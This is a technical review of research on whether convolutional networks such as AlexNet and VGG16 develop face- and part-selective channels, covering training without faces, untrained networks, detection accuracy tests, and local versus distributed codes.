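A channel that responded to only one of the 205 categories would score about 0.005, and one that responded about equally to most of them would score close to 1. The channels averaged 0.71 in the deprived network and 0.25 in the ordinary one, so those in the deprived network were also much less specific by this measure.

The result held in five more AlexNets trained without faces, each from a new random start. Each developed one or two face-selective channels, which were again less selective than those in the ordinary network. The channels also responded more to faces than to tools in a separate set of images made for brain scanning.

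Xu and colleagues also trained new final layers on top of conv5 to see what information it contained. The layers trained on the deprived network's conv5 recognised 86.5% of face images as faces, compared with 93.9% for those trained on the ordinary network's. However, they were better at telling 133 people apart, with 69.3% correct compared with 65.9%. The deprived network's conv5 can therefore support both tasks even though its individual face channels are weak.

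In the ordinary AlexNet, the two most selective face channels responded more strongly to upright faces than to upside-down ones. The deprived network's face channels showed no significant difference. This makes it less likely that animal faces shaped them, because most animals in photographs also have their eyes above their nose, which should have produced a preference for upright faces. However, the test used only 20 faces and could have missed a small preference.

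The comparison between the two AlexNets is seriously confounded because the ordinary network also trained on nearly twice as many images and 264 more classes. Either difference could have made its channels more selective. A control network trained on an equally reduced set that still contained faces would separate these effects from the effect of removing faces. The comparison also included only one ordinary AlexNet, so it doesn't show how much that network's ratio of 3.63 would vary between training runs.

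#### Removing the animals as well

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, tested the role of animals directly. They trained five network designs on Caltech-256, a collection of labelled photographs smaller than ImageNet, after removing the images of people. They then did the same without the animal images. After this training, they froze every layer except the last, which they trained to distinguish faces from objects using about 12,900 face images and 12,700 object images.

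The networks learned this almost equally well whether or not their earlier training included animals, with a mean difference of three percentage points. Most designs also recognised upright faces more often than upside-down ones. Training on animal images widened this gap by 1.5 points on average, but the change was significant by itself only in ResNet101.

So animal faces do not seem necessary for learning features that can distinguish human faces from objects. This is a weaker result than finding a face channel, because the last layer was trained on thousands of faces and could combine many features, none of which had to be selective for faces. Zhao and colleagues did not measure single convolutional channels.

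Their first experiment has a more basic problem. They used PyTorch's pretrained ImageNet networks and assumed these had trained on images with blurred faces. But Hernandez and colleagues used networks from Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, as their examples of training on *unblurred* images. If Hernandez and colleagues were right, the networks in the first experiment had seen hundreds of thousands of human faces.

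*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes a newer deprivation experiment on networks that learned to predict activity in parts of the human brain. The networks for the brain's face area were trained without images of faces, but most of their outputs still responded more to faces than to any other category, though less precisely. The paper explains this by noting that circles and other face-like arrangements occur in many objects. The training signal came from a brain area that responds to faces, so a network could learn which arrangements excite that area, guidance that object class labels don't provide.

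### Selectivity before any training

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reported face-selective units in an AlexNet with random weights. If a network has such units before any training, it is less surprising to find some after training without faces.

They measured selectivity with the face-selectivity index, which comes from research on neurons in monkeys:

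FSI = (m_face − m_other) / √((σ_face² + σ_other²) / 2).

Here m_face and m_other are the unit's average responses to faces and to all other images, and σ_face and σ_other are the standard deviations of those responses. An index of 0 means equal average responses, and an index of 1 means the averages differ by one typical standard deviation. Xu and colleagues used a ratio that leaves out the spread of responses and compares faces only with the category with the second-highest response, so their values are not comparable with this index.

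The studies also differ in what they count as a face-selective unit. Baek and colleagues define a unit as one channel at one position, which gives 43,264 units in conv5. They showed each network 200 greyscale images from each of six classes: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted a unit as face-selective if its average response to faces was significantly higher than to every other class (p < 0.001).

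In 100 untrained networks, an average of 250 conv5 units per network (0.58%) met this criterion. The share was similar in conv3 and conv4, but below 0.05% in conv1 and conv2. Chance variation between images would account for at most about 20 conv5 units, so the preferences were real for this set of images.

The face-selective units in untrained networks do not make up face channels. Baek and colleagues treated the positions of a channel separately because selectivity appeared to differ between them, and no particular filter produced most of the face-selective units. These units tolerated some changes in position, size and rotation, but their channels were not selective as a whole. In contrast, the channel conv5_151 responded to a face wherever it moved in the webcam image.

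#### Are these units responding to faces?

A random filter responds differently to different patterns, and images of the same class tend to share some pattern. Among 43,264 units, some will therefore respond most to faces just because faces differ from hands, horns, flowers and chairs in brightness, texture or rough layout. With so few classes for comparison, calling these units "face-selective" could overstate how specific their preference is to faces.

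To guard against this, Baek and colleagues matched the classes in luminance, contrast, size and position, placed every object on a scrambled background, and checked that images were about equally similar within and between classes. They also tested scrambled faces, which keep small patches of a face but rearrange them, and "texforms", which keep its texture but not its overall form. The units responded less to both kinds of altered face than to whole faces, and no more than to other objects. The units also responded more to four new sets of faces, including computer-generated ones, than to non-face images.

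These controls make it unlikely that brightness or local texture explains the result. Rough layout could still explain it, and other findings in the same paper support that explanation. In one set of comparisons, 465 units were selective for faces but 772 for horns. Baek and colleagues also tested untrained networks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39 of them, including gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose images produced more similar conv5 responses tended to have more selective units (r = 0.59), and they concluded that faces produce selective units because faces have a simple layout. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* also reports units selective for objects such as monitors, beds and chairs.

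Comparing faces with more classes would make the case for face-selective units stronger. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, a 2020 conference abstract from the same group (Song, Baek and colleagues), reports such units in an AlexNet with randomly permuted weights when faces were compared with 15 other classes. But two studies from 2026 find that these preferences often do not hold for new images.

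Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, selected units using one set of images and tested them on another. They required a much larger difference between faces and every other category (t > 7). All 36 trained networks had units that passed, but none of the 20 untrained networks met the criterion for faces, bodies and scenes. With a looser threshold (t > 3), some units in the untrained networks passed, but their selectivity did not consistently hold on the second set of images.

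Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found the same in an untrained ResNet-50. They picked units that responded more to faces than to objects and scenes, then tested them on two other image sets, one in colour on white backgrounds and one in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. The preference for faces did not carry over to these sets. In trained networks it carried over in the last stage but not in earlier stages, so selecting units on a single set of images can also be misleading after training.

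The disagreement is partly about the threshold for calling a unit selective. Baek and colleagues found that the preference held for new faces. The later studies used a harder test, changing the whole image set, including the objects and backgrounds. An untrained network therefore seems to contain many weak preferences for faces over particular alternatives, but probably no reliable face detectors.

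### What human faces add

Baek and colleagues also trained AlexNets on three image sets and measured the index again. The first set had 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces, the second was ordinary ImageNet, and the third was ImageNet plus a class of the study's own face images. Compared with untrained networks, the index fell after training on the face-reduced set and rose after training with the face class.

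It also fell after training on ordinary ImageNet. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap), the separation between trained and untrained units was 0.68 for the face-reduced set and 0.82 for ordinary ImageNet. The fall after face-reduced training is therefore weak evidence that the missing faces caused it. The rise with the third set doesn't settle the question either, because that set gave faces their own label and took them from the same collection as the test images.

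The fall after ordinary training seems to conflict with the strong face channels that Xu and colleagues found in an ordinary AlexNet. The formula may explain part of this, because training could make a unit respond more exclusively to faces and still lower its index. In an invented example, one unit averages about 1.2 for faces and 1.0 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases, so its index is 2. A second unit responds with 10 to half of the faces and 0 to every other image, including the remaining faces. Its average for faces is 5 with a standard deviation of 5, so its index is only 1.4, even though it responds only to faces.

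The training conditions differ in what they left for a network to learn from:

| Study | Human faces in training | Animal faces in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | blurred, with the rest of the head visible | mostly sharp | 142 face neurons, against 213 with ordinary images |
| Xu and colleagues | removed | kept, except for primates | 2 weakly selective channels, against 4 stronger ones |
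| Zhao and colleagues | removed, until the last layer trained on faces | kept in one version, removed in the other | faces separable from objects in both versions |
| Baek and colleagues, face-reduced set | removed | not specified | lower index than before training |
| Janini and Cichy, untrained network | none | none | preferences that fail on new images |

Random weights are probably a starting point, since an untrained network has slight preferences for many patterns, including faces, and training can strengthen them. It is less clear whether a trained face channel develops from a filter that already preferred faces, because Baek and colleagues compared groups of units before and after training and did not track individual filters.

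Training on objects then adds features for curves, round shapes and dark spots, which also occur in faces. This may be enough to explain the weak channels in the deprived AlexNets. Xu and colleagues favour a similar explanation because the deprived network represented faces much as it represented other objects. Animal faces may also contribute, but the evidence for this is weak. The lack of a preference for upright faces counts against it, and removing animals from the training images made little difference in most of Zhao and colleagues' networks.

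Networks trained on blurred faces may still have so many face neurons because a blurred head is enough to teach a filter to respond to a skin-coloured oval below hair and above shoulders. Such a filter will also respond to a sharp head. Blurred faces did keep some useful information, since covering faces completely reduced the networks' accuracy more than blurring them did. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on images with covered faces. Counting the face neurons in those networks would show how many depend on what the blur leaves visible.

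Training on sharp human faces seems to make face channels strong and specific. One channel in the ordinary AlexNet responded 6.66 times as strongly to faces as to any other category, while no channel in the first deprived network had a ratio above 1.36. This supports the earlier guess that human faces were the main influence on conv5_151. But the deprived network was also trained on fewer images and classes, so the missing faces may account for only part of the difference.

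A network may not need class labels to learn to detect faces. Janini and Cichy examined eight ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs by self-supervision, which uses no labels and trains a network to represent an image similarly after low-level changes to it. In the networks' last stage, 3.6% of the units were face-selective, and as a group these units responded more to faces than to objects, bodies, scenes or symbols in both test sets. A network can therefore learn to detect faces without predicting classes, though AlexNet's face channel may still have developed because faces helped it predict labels.

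## How accurately single channels detect parts

A channel that on average responds more strongly to faces than to other things can still be a poor face detector. It may miss many faces, or respond to so many other things that a high activation is only weak evidence of a face. Yosinski and colleagues didn't count either kind of error for conv5_151, but later researchers have counted both for other channels, including one that responds to people's heads.

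### Why a channel's best images overstate it

Researchers usually name a channel after the images that activate it most. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) give an example of how misleading this can be. They recorded AlexNet's responses to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Of the 60 images that most activated one unit in fc6, 59 showed monarch butterflies. Those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the set. The other monarch images were spread over the unit's whole range of activation, and 72 did not activate it at all.

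A channel's top images can also all show the same thing even if most images that give it a moderately high activation show something else. A fair test has to set an activation threshold and count the errors on both sides of it. *Recall*, or the hit rate, is the share of all instances of a part that activate the channel above the threshold. *Precision* is the share of responses above the threshold that are correct. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of images without the part that activate the channel above the threshold.

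Average precision (AP) combines recall and precision without requiring a choice of threshold. To calculate it, one ranks all responses from strongest to weakest and records the precision at each correct response. AP is the mean of these values over all instances of the part, with zero for any instance the channel misses. For example, if there are four heads and the channel finds three of them with its first, second and fourth strongest responses, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 0, so the AP is 69 out of 100.

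#### Overlap with labelled regions

Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, measured how well a channel outlines a thing, using a method called Network Dissection. It needs images in which people have labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. The method enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels where the channel's activation is in its top 0.5% for the whole dataset. With M as the marked pixels and L as the pixels that people labelled with some concept, both counted over many images, the score is the intersection over union:

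IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it gets the name of the highest-scoring one.

This threshold is low. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels and dogs cover 1,000 pixels, the two regions need to share only 77 pixels to meet it. The threshold is this low partly because the size of the marked region is fixed. When a concept covers ten times as many pixels as the channel marks, the score can't exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct.

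By this standard, 49 channels in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet were object detectors, for 21 kinds of object. Dog detectors were the most common. An AlexNet trained on the Places scene dataset had 81 detectors, for 40 kinds. These counts are useful for comparing networks, but they don't measure how often a channel is wrong.

### The PASCAL-Part experiment

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari ran a much stricter test in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* They used PASCAL-Part, a dataset of photographs in which people have outlined parts such as a cow's muzzle or a bicycle's saddle. They merged some parts and dropped tiny or rare ones, which left 105 parts from 16 object classes.

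Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further, to detect the 20 object classes of the PASCAL VOC collection. One of these classes is "person". The test had five steps:

1. They cut each object out of its photograph with a little background and resized it for the network. When testing for cow heads, they used only the crops of cows.
2. They treated every peak in a channel's activation map as a detection, however low the peak was, and used the activation as its score.
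3. They adjusted the position and shape of each detection. The region that a conv5 value depends on is square and often much larger than a part. For each pairing of a channel with a part, they therefore fitted a *box regression*, a linear function that predicts the part's box from the position of the peak and the three-by-three block of activations around it.
4. They removed duplicate boxes, counted a box as correct if its IoU with an outlined part was at least 0.4, and calculated the AP.
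5. They searched for sets of channels that worked well together. A genetic algorithm started with 200 random sets of about five channels each, then recombined and altered them for 100 generations, favouring sets whose pooled detections had a higher AP.

These conditions favoured the network. It did not have to find the object first, and the test used images from its own training set.

The best single conv5 channel for each part had a mean AP of 19.0, and the best combination of channels had a mean of 24.2. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as detected if its best combination had an AP above 30, a threshold they considered generous. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. Judged on recall alone, 71 parts had a combination that found at least half of their instances. For many parts, the network therefore has channels that respond to most instances but also to too many other things.

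The scores vary widely between parts:

| Part | Best conv1 channel | Best conv5 channel | Best conv5 combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Cat's head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Person's hair | 3.9 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Cow's head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| Cat's ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Cat's eye | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
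| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 |

Larger parts generally had higher AP, with a correlation of 0.7 between AP and the part's size relative to the object. People's heads and bicycle wheels had high AP for their size, and the network also relied on such parts to recognise the objects.

#### How much the box regression contributes

Without the box regression, the mean AP of the best conv5 channels fell from 19.0 to 6.1. The regression is defensible because a channel that always responds at the same place relative to a head carries information about where the head is. However, the conv1 scores suggest that the regression can also make a channel look better at detecting parts than it is.

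A conv1 channel covers only 11 by 11 pixels and responds to simple edges or colours, yet the best one scored 48.7 for horses' torsos. In a crop that contains only a horse, the torso is large and usually near the middle. The regression receives the position of each peak, so it can often place a plausible box without any evidence of a torso. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed the regression, the conv1 scores for such large parts fell to zero.

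The score of 65.2 for the torso in conv5 is therefore less impressive than it looks. For people's heads, the conv5 channel scored 58.2 and the best conv1 channel scored only 6.6 with the same help, so most of the conv5 score must come from what that channel responds to. The genetic algorithm found no second channel that would improve the score for people's heads, although it added 33 channels to the first one for cows' heads.

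### How much comes from ImageNet

The 58.2 is the closest published figure to an accuracy for conv5_151, but it comes from a network fine-tuned on images in which every person was labeled, though heads were not labeled separately. Further training can also change what a channel detects. Zhou, Bau and Torralba followed a channel that detected white dogs in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and found that it detected waterfalls after the network learned to classify scenes.

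Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained differently. The table gives the mean AP of the best combinations for all 105 parts. VGG16 is a deeper ImageNet network with 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. For VGG16, the columns are the last layers of the third, fourth and fifth blocks.

| Network | Training | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
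| AlexNet | ImageNet, then PASCAL objects | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | PASCAL objects only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| AlexNet | Places scenes | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet, then PASCAL objects | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |

Fine-tuning raised AlexNet's conv5 average by only one point, so most of its ability to detect parts came from training on ImageNet. Detection of people's heads could still have improved a lot, because the average covers 105 parts and the paper gives no separate score for heads in the ImageNet-only network.

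Training on scenes produced clearly weaker part detection. Greater depth alone did not help, since VGG16 scored slightly lower than AlexNet when both were trained only on ImageNet. VGG16's third block scored much lower than AlexNet's third layer, but six more convolutional layers follow that block, so the network can form its part detectors later.

Some evidence about faces comes from *Correlation-Based Face Detection for Recognizing Faces in Videos*, in which Hsu, Wu and colleagues used the same network as Yosinski and colleagues to locate faces in YouTube videos. The network had no extra training on people. For each video, a program selected a channel whose activation was high and varied little between frames. The researchers projected the channel's activation back to the pixels by deconvolution, compared the results for neighbouring frames, and cut out the region with the strongest response.

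Two face-recognition networks then matched people from these cut-outs. They were up to 88.9% and 93.0% accurate, compared with 87.8% and 90.4% when a conventional face detector made the cut-outs. A single channel in this network can therefore locate a face well enough for practical use when a face is present. But all the videos contained faces, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. The selected channel could also differ between videos, and Hsu and colleagues do not name conv5_151.

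### What people see in the strongest responses

A test with labelled parts can miss a channel that responds to an unlabelled part, such as a car's door handle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also asked two expert annotators to judge all 256 conv5 channels of the fine-tuned AlexNet for each of the 16 classes. For each of these 4,096 combinations of channel and class, an annotator looked at the ten images of the class that activated the channel most, with the active regions highlighted. If the regions showed the same thing in at least seven images, the annotator named it. On a class that both annotators judged, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

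On average, 7% of the channels, or 18 of 256, marked a part of the object. Another 3% marked background such as grass or sky, and 10% marked other things, most often colours and textures. The annotators found no consistent pattern for most channels.

These percentages are for one class at a time, so the layer may have more than 18 channels that mark parts. A channel for dogs' ears, for example, may not respond consistently to anything in pictures of cars. Measuring one class at a time also makes the result hard to compare with the earlier crowdworker study of scene and object networks, in which about 60% of the channels in each layer had a precision above 75%. The crowdworkers judged each channel's strongest responses across all images, which are the most likely to show a clear preference, and they could name colours, textures or whole objects as well as parts.

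The judgements also show how much a test on top images can inflate the number of detectors. By this method, 59 of the labelled parts had a channel that marked them, compared with 34 in the AP test. A channel needed only seven good images out of ten to pass, and its responses to the remaining images did not count against it. It also didn't have to locate the part as precisely as in the AP test. The annotators named another 29 parts that PASCAL-Part does not label, including a dog's forehead and a bicycle's spokes.

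### Whether hidden layers contain object detectors

Gale and colleagues deny that the hidden layers of ImageNet-trained networks contain object detectors. They compared several measures of how selective a unit is for an ImageNet class, using most of the channels in conv5 and more than half of the units in fc6 and fc7. No unit responded to every image of one class more strongly than to any image of another class. The best unit did this for 8% of monarch butterfly images.

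They also looked for the threshold that best separates each class from the rest, measured by informedness:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1,

where specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. A useless unit scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The best unit, again for monarchs, reached 0.91, but Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate above 99% for it.

The reported figure is the share of images above the threshold that are not monarchs. It can't be the false-alarm rate under the paper's definition, because an informedness of 0.91 is possible only if at most 9% of the non-monarch images exceed the threshold. The reported share is high largely because monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the images. Even if all 1,241 monarchs exceeded the threshold, 9% of the other 720,000 images would be about 65,000 false alarms, or 98% of the images above the threshold.

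Human faces appear in 17% of ImageNet photographs, far more than monarch butterflies do. If a hypothetical unit had a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 80% of the images above its threshold would be correct if it detected faces, but only about 3% if it detected monarchs.

#### When a false alarm is a correct response

Class labels are also the wrong standard for a part detector. A channel that responded equally to all dogs and to nothing else would be a perfect dog detector. But ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred classes, so if the classes were equally large and the channel were scored as a detector for any one breed, more than 99% of its responses would count as errors.

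AlexNet's conv5_183 channel may detect dogs. Gale and colleagues showed people images optimised to excite each conv5 channel, and everyone who saw the images for conv5_183 recognised dogs in them. The photograph that activated the channel most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation relative to the others was "monitor". A test based on single classes can't show how well this channel detects dogs.

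The same problem applies to parts that several classes share. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that some conv5 channels detected wheels well on both cars and bicycles. If such a channel were scored as a car detector, its correct responses to bicycle wheels would count as false alarms. Testing conv5_151 as a detector for the class "lion" would likewise count its responses to people and cats as errors.

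Gale and colleagues partly addressed this by testing units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in the networks VGG16 and GoogLeNet. Even when they counted school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses all as correct, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated each unit most showed no bus. For some units, none of the 100 images showed a bus. The units might still respond to something that buses share with other vehicles, but the images had no part labels to check this against.

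The PASCAL-Part experiment does score channels on parts, and the channels still failed on most of them. Its scores can also be checked against a looser definition of a detector that Gale and colleagues consider, in which a channel must have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. Recall and precision must therefore both exceed 50% at the same threshold. Under PASCAL's scoring rules, an AP below 25 rules this out, because finding half of the instances at 50% precision would already contribute 25 points. An AP above 75 guarantees it. The channel for people's heads, with an AP of 58.2, could meet this definition, while the best channel for cats' eyes, at 4.3, does not.

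So the class-based test doesn't show that part detectors are absent, but the part-based test shows that accurate ones are uncommon among single channels.

### Where face-selective channels lie

Yosinski and colleagues found their face channel in the last convolutional layer, and the single channel that best detected people's heads in PASCAL-Part was also in the last convolutional layer. The best channel for heads scored 6.6 in conv1, 8.7 in conv2, 33.8 in conv3, 44.9 in conv4 and 58.2 in conv5, with the largest rise between conv2 and conv3.

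In *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, Malakhova looked for face-selective filters in an ImageNet-trained VGG16. She used 300 images of faces, dogs, cars and objects that look like faces. For each filter, she took the highest activation in each image and rescaled these values to between 0 and 1. The filter's selectivity for faces was the sum of its values for face images divided by the sum for all images.

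Most of the face-selective units were in the fully connected layers. Among the convolutional layers, they were relatively common in the last part of the fourth block and throughout the fifth. There were more filters for dogs than for faces, as one would expect from ImageNet's classes.

The threshold for calling a filter selective was only 0.01. With four categories of equal size, a filter with no preference would score about 0.25 for each. Applied literally, the threshold would make almost every filter selective for all four categories, which does not fit the differences between layers that Malakhova reports. Malakhova may have counted filters by a rule that the paper does not describe. The study is therefore only weak evidence that face-selective filters appear in late layers, and it does not estimate how accurately they detect faces.

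### Faces or face-like features

An electrical socket can look like a face although it has no eyes, nose or mouth. Objects like this can test what a face detector responds to. If the detector responds to the socket, it doesn't need a real face. If it still responds after someone shuffles the pieces of the image, it doesn't need them to be arranged like a face either.

In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained VGG16 networks on different tasks and tested them on 32 faces, 32 face-like objects and 32 ordinary objects of the same kinds. For each layer, they measured how much the activation patterns differed between each pair of images. They then checked whether the face-like objects grouped with the faces or with the ordinary objects.

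In the network trained only to classify objects, the face-like objects were closer to real faces up to layer 11, and became closer to ordinary objects only from layer 13, the last convolutional layer. The similarity to faces in the first layers can't come from face detection, because those layers respond only to simple patterns such as edges and colours. In layer 13, the activations still correlated both with grouping the face-like objects with faces (0.31) and with grouping them with ordinary objects (0.43). A network trained only to identify people separated real faces from both kinds of object much earlier.

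Gupta and Dobs also covered parts of the face-like objects to find which regions led a network to classify them as faces. For the object-trained network, the "mouth" regions contributed more to the answer "face" than to "object" (0.64 against 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1), while the "eye" regions contributed less to "face" than to "object" (0.42 against 0.56). Only the network trained both to classify objects and to identify people relied mainly on the eyes. So an object-trained network can treat some objects as similar to faces without using the features that people find most important.

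In monkeys, a cell can appear to detect faces while responding mostly to separate features. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, recorded from face cells, neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. These cells also preferred face-like objects to ordinary ones. When the researchers cut the images into quarters and shuffled them, this preference fell to 37% of its original size in one brain region and 57% in another. The same preference in people's ratings of how easily they could see a face fell to 15%. The quarters containing the "eyes", shown one at a time, produced about 75% of the cells' original preference.

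Sharma and colleagues then used the features of an ImageNet-trained convolutional network to predict the cells' responses, fitting the model only to images of objects that did not look like faces. The fitted model still predicted which recording sites would prefer face-like objects, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76 in the two regions. General object features can therefore account for much of this preference. However, each prediction combined many of the network's features, so the result does not show that any single channel behaves like a face cell.

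Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, tested newer models with 400 face-like regions that people had described as animals, cartoon characters or other non-human things. They compared each region with a version cut into 64 shuffled tiles and with a background patch from the same photograph. One model, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, placed 5.0% of the intact regions in the category "human", compared with 8.5% of the shuffled regions and 9.0% of the backgrounds, so its choice of "human" did not depend on the arrangement of a face.

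People had also judged these faces to be non-human, so the transformer's low rate for "human" was correct and does not show that it failed to detect the faces. It assigned most regions to some kind of face, but four of its five options were kinds of face. Models that answer in words gave less stable results. LLaVA-1.5, for example, called 59% of the intact regions human and only 25% of the shuffled ones, but this difference disappeared when Chen and colleagues reworded the categories. RetinaFace, a program built to detect real faces, accepted only about 1% of the face-like regions, so an accurate face detector need not respond to such objects.

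None of these experiments tested a single channel of an ImageNet-trained convolutional network. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that the two most face-selective channels in an ordinary AlexNet responded more to upright faces than to upside-down ones, so these channels can't simply be responding to eyes and mouths in any position and orientation. But turning a face upside down also turns each eye and mouth upside down, so the test doesn't show whether the channels depend on the orientation of each feature or on how the features are arranged.

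To test whether conv5_151 detects whole faces or only features such as eyes, one could compare its highest activation for face-like objects and for real faces, with the images intact and with their pieces shuffled. The pieces would have to be large enough to keep each eye whole. If shuffling made little difference, the channel would be better described as a detector of eyes or similar features. Its responses to cats and lions fit either description, since their faces share both the features and the arrangement of human faces.

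## Whether a part is represented by one channel or by several

Even if no single channel detects a part well, several channels together may still carry good information about it. Yosinski and colleagues thought that the later convolutional layers seldom work this way. They called the representations in these layers "somewhat local", meaning that channels tend to correspond to natural parts such as wheels and faces. In a fully distributed code, by contrast, each part corresponds to a pattern across many channels, and no single channel identifies it. They suggested that if the code is local, a new classifier trained on conv4 or conv5 might benefit from a bias towards using only a few channels.

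### A face in three channels

Suppose a layer has three channels, and the images contain faces, flowers and wheels. This invented table gives the three activations for each thing:

| | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Face | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Flower | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Wheel | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 2) |

In the local code, the first channel is a perfect face detector. In the distributed code, the first channel responds just as strongly to flowers and the second just as strongly to wheels, so neither can identify a face alone. But the sum

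(a₁ + a₂ − a₃) / 2

is 2 for a face and 0 for a flower or a wheel. A set of weights like this is a *direction* in the space of activations. A single channel is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for every other channel.

Both codes contain the same information, and the next layer can use either, since fc6 computes weighted sums of conv5 values. So we can't determine from classification accuracy which code a network uses. A network with 256 channels could also represent a part with one channel, all of them, or any number in between.

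### Channels that respond to several things

The clearest exception that Yosinski and colleagues reported is conv5_2, the channel that responds to both dog faces and flowers. Its nine strongest training images show no flowers, so someone who looked only at those images, or at their deconvolved versions, would have called it a dog-face channel.

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* describes a conv5 channel that responds to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. The annotators could see this because they judged each class separately. In a single ranking of all images, one of the three parts might have filled the top places and hidden the others.

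One explanation is that such a channel detects a single feature that people have no name for. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues considered this possible for the wheel, leg and paw channel. All three parts are where an object touches the ground, so the channel might respond to a pattern common there. One could test this by showing the network wheels on a plain background and other things that stand on the ground, such as table legs. Yosinski and colleagues also thought that a network might divide the world into different parts than people would.

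The other explanation is that the channel combines several unrelated features, which researchers call *polysemanticity*. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains how it could arise from *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has independent directions. For example, suppose the distributed code above also represents text, with the activations (2, 2, 2). Four things now share three channels, and the face direction gives a response of 1 for text. Subtracting 1 and rectifying removes this response but keeps a response of 1 for faces. Errors would still occur occasionally, because text that activates the channels twice as strongly would give the same response as a face.

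The varied images that activate a channel can also be versions of one familiar thing. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) treat the human and lion faces that activate the face channel as *facets* of one feature. To find a hidden channel's facets, they took the 1,000 validation images or patches that activated it most and grouped them by their activations in the same layer. They averaged 15 images from the middle of each group, then optimised each average to activate the channel more strongly. The facets looked much alike in conv1 and conv2. From conv3 upward they differed more, first in pose and colour and then, in later layers, in the type of object.

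This method shows variety that a single optimised image would miss, but it can't show which explanation is right. The researcher chooses the number of groups in advance, so the method returns several facets for any channel, whether or not they belong together. Even *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* leaves open what some units in fc6 and fc7 represent. Optimising an image for one fc6 unit kept producing a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever the starting point.

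### Whether channels are special directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued that single units have no special status, which would leave no obvious reason to study channels rather than other directions. Let φ(x) be the vector of a layer's activations for image x. To inspect unit i, one finds the images with the highest φ(x) · e_i, where e_i is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random vector v, both for a network that reads handwritten digits and for AlexNet, using images the networks had not trained on. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

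This comparison relies on looking at a few rows of top images. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested the same idea by using the overlap score described earlier to count how many labelled concepts had a detector. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe the test at greater length in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They replaced the 256 conv5 channels of an AlexNet trained on scenes with 256 random combinations of those channels by rotating the activation space.

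A rotation mixes channels without losing information, since rotating back recovers the original values exactly. Suppose channel a₁ is 2 for a face and 0 for a wheel, and channel a₂ is the reverse. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new channels, (a₁ − a₂)/√2 and (a₁ + a₂)/√2. A face now gives (1.4, 1.4) and a wheel gives (−1.4, 1.4), so the second new channel can't distinguish them.

Randomly rotating all 256 channels reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The number also fell in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, though by less, since that network started with fewer detectors. The rotation barely reduced classification accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the last three layers of a scene network, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with rotated channels and to 51.9% with the original ones.

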